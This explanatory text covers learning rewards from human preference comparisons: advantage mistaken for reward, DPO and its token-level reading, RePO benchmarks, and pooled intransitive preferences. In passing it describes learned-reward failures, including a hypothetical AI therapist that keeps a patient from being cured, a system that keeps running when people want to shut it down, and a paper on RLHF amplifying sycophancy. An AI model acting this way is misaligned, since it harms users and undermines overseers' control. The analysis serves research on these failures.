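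The value of a state measures how much better it is to be there than in the common state. A robot at the means has avoided an average wait of 15 steps, and the long-run average reward is 1.12 per step, so the value of the means is about 15 · 1.12, or 16.76. A robot at the goal is about to collect 20 in a step that would earn 1.12 on average, so the value of the goal is 20 − 1.12, or 18.88.

Now suppose people compare pairs of single steps that start in the same state. Rewards belong to states in this model, and the value of a state includes its own reward. The starting state's reward cancels, so people's preferences depend only on the values of the two states reached. The robot assumes that they depend on the rewards of those states. To fit the comparisons, its learned reward r̂ must satisfy

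r̂(s) − r̂(s′) = V(s) − V(s′)

for every pair of states that people compare. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the example, people starting from the common state compare remaining there with reaching the means. Starting from the means, they compare remaining there with reaching the goal. These two comparisons connect all three states.

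Apart from the constant, the robot learns rewards of 0, 16.76 and 18.88. Under this reward, going round earns an average of 2.10 per step and staying at the means earns 16.76. The robot therefore goes to the means and stays there, which is the worst it can do under the true reward. The person had correct beliefs and the robot had unlimited data, so neither better information for the person nor more comparisons of this kind would help.

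With an escape probability of 1/15, Marklund and colleagues' theorem gives the same outcome for any prize above about 1.08, so the prize doesn't have to be large. If the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value rather than pure value, the robot in this example still stays at the means once value makes up more than about 13% of the mixture. Marklund and colleagues also prove that any fixed share of value, however small, is enough if the prize is large enough and the escape probability small enough.

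With longer segments, the robot should learn some combination of reward and value, and the paper says that this also leads to severe misalignment. But its theorem about learning covers only single-step segments, and the paper acknowledges that a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of the two in practice.

They expect trouble wherever a robot can't return to the goal often but can linger at an unrewarding step on the way. In an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a program trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to fetch the key it needed. This fits their account, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Their other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist might keep asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and never build up to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and the reward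 would stop. A system that people want to shut down might keep running to collect more reward for steps towards shutting down.

### Why one error cancels and the other builds up

Under both mistakes, the learned reward for a step reflects its future consequences, but the two rewards differ when the robot goes round a loop. The optimal advantage adds the value of the state the robot enters and subtracts the value of the state it leaves. If the robot stays at the means, both values are 16.76 and cancel, which leaves the true reward of −1 minus the long-run average of 1.12, or −2.12. If the learned reward is the value itself, nothing is subtracted, and the robot collects 16.76 at every step.

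In the comparisons that Marklund and colleagues analyse, both steps start in the same state, so subtracting that state's value wouldn't change anyone's answer. People who judged by the change in expected return, the version of regret that counts luck, would make the same choices as people who judged by bootstrapped return. The robot would learn the same reward from them and stay at the means, even though their judgments account for the value of the starting state. It can attach rewards only to the state it reaches, and such a reward cannot subtract the value of the state it left.

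Suppose the robot could instead give each step its own reward, depending on the states where the step starts and ends. If people compare only steps from the same state, their answers don't show how rewards for steps from different states compare. The robot could learn the advantages, the values, or the advantages plus any bonus for each starting state, and all would fit the answers equally well.

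Comparisons between steps from different states remove this freedom, and the value of the starting state then determines the outcome. The table shows what the robot would do in the three-state example, calculated for single-step comparisons.

| Pairs of steps | Learned reward can depend on | People judge by change in expected return | People judge by bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same start | State reached | Stays at the means | Stays at the means |
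| Same start | Whole step | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Different starts | Whole step | Goes round | Stays at the means |

In the bottom row, bootstrapped return makes the robot credit each step with its true reward plus the value of the state reached, so staying at the means earns 15.76 per step and going round earns 3.21. With the change in expected return, staying earns −2.12 and going round earns 0. The experiments on advantage mistaken for reward belong to this favourable case because they used random starting states and let the learned reward depend on both the action and the state.

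The long-run average criterion does not cause the problem. A robot that learns the advantages goes round under the same criterion, and one that has learned rewards of 0, 16.76 and 18.88 stays at the means even if it discounts the future, unless the discount factor γ is below about 0.11.

The criterion does affect the constant added to every reward, and this constant is harmless in a task that never ends but can matter in one that does. On the board of nine squares, the state values are all negative except for the charger's, which is 0. A robot that used them as rewards would go straight to the charger. If the learned rewards were all 5 higher, it would stay one square short of the charger and step into the edge forever, earning 4 each time.

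People's actual feedback may fall between the two statistics. Suppose people applied the weights fitted in the delivery study by Knox and colleagues (0.94 for the final state's value and −0.53 for the starting state's) to single steps in the three-state example, and the robot could give each step its own reward. Staying at the means would earn 5.87 per step and going round only 1.98, so the robot would stay. If the final state's value had a weight of 1, the starting state's would need a weight of −0.86 or lower to keep the robot from staying.

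This calculation doesn't predict what would happen elsewhere, because the weights are averages from a different task. In the delivery task itself, the partial return model did well with enough comparisons. One likely reason is that its reward function had only six weights, for features such as road surfaces and coins, so it couldn't reward the van merely for being near its destination. A restricted reward function can prevent this error, as long as its features don't include the means to the goal.

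### When the environment changes

As the example of the new passage on the board showed, even exact advantages are safe as rewards only in the environment where the robot learned them. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, with fixed transition probabilities, replacing the reward with the advantages lowers every policy's value from a given state by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies, including the bad ones, stays the same. This happens because the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. If the transition probabilities change, the values no longer cancel and the ranking can change.

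In the three-state example, the optimal advantages are −1.12 for staying in the common state, −2.12 for staying at the means and 0 for everything else. None of them shows the prize of 20. If the route to the goal closes, so that moving from the means now leads back to the common state, the best policy under the true reward is to stay in the common state, where the robot loses nothing. But the learned reward still penalises staying there, so the robot keeps going to the means and back, losing 1 each time.

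A learner that correctly assumes regret can still learn the advantages instead of a reward, because comparisons by regret can't rule the advantages out. Another constraint is needed, and in the delivery study the six features provided much of it. A weight for driving on brick still applies on a new map, unlike an advantage for turning left at a particular square.

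## Comparisons between language model responses

A person helping to train a chatbot usually sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the conversation so far, the action is a whole response, and the segment is a single step. The standard feedback model therefore gives each response a single score, its reward. Training then steers the language model towards high-scoring responses, as if the conversation ended after each one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that this amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, and describes the training of ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow this way.

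This is a strange way to treat a conversation, because rewards in a task with many steps are supposed to be added up across the steps. The developers did not explain the choice, and the comparisons cannot justify it, because one-step comparisons judged by partial return give no information about the discount factor.

### A score that already looks ahead

The same computation makes sense if the score is an optimal advantage. Suppose a user reports that a program keeps crashing. The chatbot can guess at a fix, which is worth 1 now and leads to a conversation worth 2, or ask for the error message, which is worth 0 now but leads to a conversation worth 5. Without discounting, the action values are 3 and 5, so the optimal advantages are −2 and 0. People who judge by regret prefer asking with probability 0.88, and the fitted score for asking is 2 higher. A system that picks the higher score and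 ignores the future will ask for the error message, which is the better choice.

For single turns, this reinterpretation changes nothing in practice, because the same code produces the same model. The reinterpretation also doesn't depend on regret, since bootstrapped return with correct expectations predicts the same choices when both responses follow the same prompt.

The interpretation matters when a designer adds up scores over many turns, for example to train a chatbot on whole conversations or an agent that repairs a program in many steps. Exact advantages would still favour the right behaviour, but errors in the fitted scores accumulate, as they did in the loops on the board of nine squares. If the best response at each turn has an advantage of 0 but gets a score of 0.5, twenty turns total 10 and two turns total 1, so the system scores higher by prolonging the conversation. If the score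 is −0.5 instead, the system scores higher by ending the conversation early.

A designer might still want a true reward function because it would carry over better to a changed environment. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* notes that such a function would also let a language model improve from the long-term results of its responses. But learning one under the regret model takes a lot of computation even on small grids, and would be much harder for a language model.

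### Learning a policy without a reward

The link between advantages and policies also makes it possible to skip the reward function. Language model training usually rewards a high score but charges the model for moving away from a *reference model*, which is normally the same model before this stage of training. The charge is α times the KL divergence between the two. In each state, the best policy π maximises

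Σ π(a | s) · Q\*(s, a) − α · Σ π(a | s) · log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

The probabilities must add up to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero, as in the derivation of the Boltzmann rule, gives

π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)) / α)

V\*(s) is the value of the state with the charge included, and it is also the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

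A\*(s, a) = α · log(π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

If the reference model gives every action the same probability, this formula is, apart from a constant, the one behind contrastive preference learning (Hejna and colleagues). *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses the version with a reference policy. In both versions, the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so the learner can't add an arbitrary constant to every advantage.

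*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced in 2023, does the same for whole responses. Its derivation starts from partial return and treats a response as a single step with nothing after it. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of contrastive preference learning, with one-step segments that start in the same state.

Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.02 and response B a probability of 0.04, and a person prefers A. After some training, the model gives A 0.04 and B 0.02. The ratios to the reference are 2 and 0.5, so with α = 1 the predicted probability of the person's choice is

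2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8

The loss on this comparison has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22. With α = 0.1, the prediction would be only 0.53, and the model would have to shift the odds between A and B by a factor of about a million to reach 0.8. A small α therefore lets the comparisons move the model far from the reference.

Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot arm tasks, using 64-step segments. They generated the comparisons from each segment's regret, which they estimated using an expert policy. When they labelled every pair of segments, the method beat the alternatives based on reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks. The labels followed the regret model that the method assumes, so these results show how the method performs when its feedback model is correct.

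The results were mixed when people made the comparisons, with only 100 or 500 per dataset. On one hopping-robot dataset, the method scored 109, compared with 89 for a method that learned a reward first. On one walking-robot dataset, it scored 48, compared with 72 for the other method. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the feedback model was wrong for the walking robot, because a single person had labelled the clips by following rules planned in advance.

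### One token at a time

A language model writes a response one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Suppose people prefer the response whose tokens have the higher total reward. With the charge included in the values, the best policy satisfies

α · log(π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

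where s′ is the text with the new token added. When we sum this over a response, the values of the intermediate states cancel. The value after the last token is 0, and the value of the prompt is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is the DPO formula. DPO can therefore learn the best policy for any rewards on individual tokens, and the logarithm of each token's ratio, times α, is its optimal advantage.

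In the example with α = 1, suppose response A has two tokens with ratios of 4 and 0.5. Their advantages are 1.39 and −0.69, which sum to 0.69, the logarithm of 2. One comparison constrains only such totals, so a learner needs other responses that share some of the tokens to tell which tokens matter.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The token scores picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the researchers present only examples and do not measure how often the scores pick out the right tokens.

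The token-level reading also explains why the probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training. The log ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the reference model's own responses, is the negative of a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses first, and the average log ratio for those responses then has to fall as the trained model moves away from the reference.

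The derivation is a version of the special case in which partial return and regret agree, so it assumes complete responses to the same prompt and no randomness. If people compare unfinished answers, the value of the final state no longer drops out. In a long conversation, the user's replies also introduce randomness, and the person judging may or may not blame the chatbot for a bad one. In both cases, the choice of segment statistic matters, as it does for short clips of robots.

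### Building regret into training

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* proposes a method for this setting, regret-based preference optimisation (RePO). Its version of regret compares the best achievable value with what the policy that wrote the response, μ, would go on to get:

V\*(s) − Q^μ(s, a) = −α · (log(π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) − D)

D measures how far μ is expected to diverge from the optimal policy in the rest of the response. The first term in the bracket is the DPO score, and D lowers it when a poor continuation is likely. RePO estimates D by averaging log(μ / π) over the remaining tokens of the response, using the model being trained as π. If the probabilities under μ were not recorded, a simpler version assumes that μ gave each token in the response a probability of 1.

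The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. For general conversation, they used about 16,000 synthetic comparisons between responses from four other models. For mathematics, they used about 69,000 pairs in which a correct solution was preferred to an incorrect one. They compared RePO with DPO and several variants, and with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which assumes that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. The table gives some of the results, as win rates on Arena-Hard, a test of general conversation, and as percentages of correct answers on the two mathematics tests.

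| Test | Model | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO on most tests. On AlpacaEval 2, another test of conversation, the smaller model's win rate was 36.6% with RePO and 23.9% with DPO. The size of RePO's lead is less certain, because the paper reports two different scores for DPO on MATH with the larger model. RePO's score is the same in both comparisons, but its lead is 9 points in one and 2 points in the other, where DPO scores 63.7.

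The researchers also cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions and added pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the shortened one. With 30,000 such pairs, the smaller model's GSM8K score rose by 5.2 points under DPO and fell by 0.2 under RePO. They conclude that RePO already accounts for a human tendency to judge unfinished reasoning more harshly.

These results are not evidence about how people judge, because a rule supplied the labels for the mathematics problems and the shortened solutions, and language models judged the conversations. RePO's advantage over DPO may come from taking account of which model wrote each response, which could help regardless of who or what supplied the labels. KTO starts from a different theory of human judgement and did better on several tests. A direct test would be to have people compare unfinished answers, then check whether their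 choices depend on how the same model would probably have continued.

### When no single reward fits

All these methods assume that the comparisons reflect a single reward, but developers usually pool comparisons from many people. As Zeng and colleagues note, a reward can represent preferences only if they are complete (any two options can be ranked) and transitive (preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C). A group's preferences can violate these conditions even if every member's preferences satisfy them.

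Suppose three equally large groups rank a brief, a detailed and a friendly response:

- The first group prefers brief to detailed to friendly.
- The second prefers detailed to friendly to brief.
- The third prefers friendly to brief to detailed.

If two thirds of people prefer a brief response to a detailed one, two thirds prefer the detailed one to a friendly one, and two thirds prefer the friendly one to the brief one, then no set of scores can reproduce these majorities. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, which wrongly suggests that people don't care which one they get. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem even though it doesn't train a separate reward model, because it fits the same kind of score through the language model's log-probabilities.

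The logistic rule is even stricter, since it fixes how large each majority must be. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies how training on comparisons can make a chatbot agree with users' mistaken beliefs. Shapira and colleagues prove that if some reward fits the comparisons exactly, the average reward of agreeing responses exceeds that of correcting ones by the average log-odds in favour of agreement. They also construct a case with four responses where no reward fits exactly. Responses a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. The average log-odds in favour of agreement are 0.32, but the best-fitting reward is on average 0.07 higher for the correcting responses.

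This case shows that a fitted score can rank two responses in the opposite order from the comparisons, but pooling people with different consistent rankings cannot explain it. A person with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of the three preferences, so the three percentages for a pool of such people add up to at most 200. Here they add up to 256, so some of the people would have to be inconsistent.

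The meaning of the fitted score depends on which responses people compared. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate against the mix of responses in the data equals its actual win rate, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. The table applies this to the preferences that Shapira and colleagues chose, with a comparison of a response with itself counted as half a win.

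| Response | Share of the data | Average win rate | Win rate if all four were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (agrees) | 10% | 43% | 38% |
| b (agrees) | 50% | 51% | 59% |
| c (corrects) | 30% | 54% | 45% |
| d (corrects) | 10% | 43% | 58% |

With the original mix, c has the highest score. If all four responses were equally common, b would score highest, because it would be compared with d more often and is nearly always preferred to d. The highest-scoring response changes from one that corrects the user to one that agrees, although nobody's preferences have changed. Such a score is neither a reward nor an optimal advantage for any particular person.

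The mix of people giving feedback also matters. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the fitted score ranks every trajectory as that group does. With three possible trajectories, more than two thirds of the data is always enough. In a simulated running task, most of the comparisons came from users who wanted a speed of 0, and the rest from users who wanted a speed of 5. The learned reward overrated the behaviour the majority wanted, but it still ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, the only preference all the users shared.
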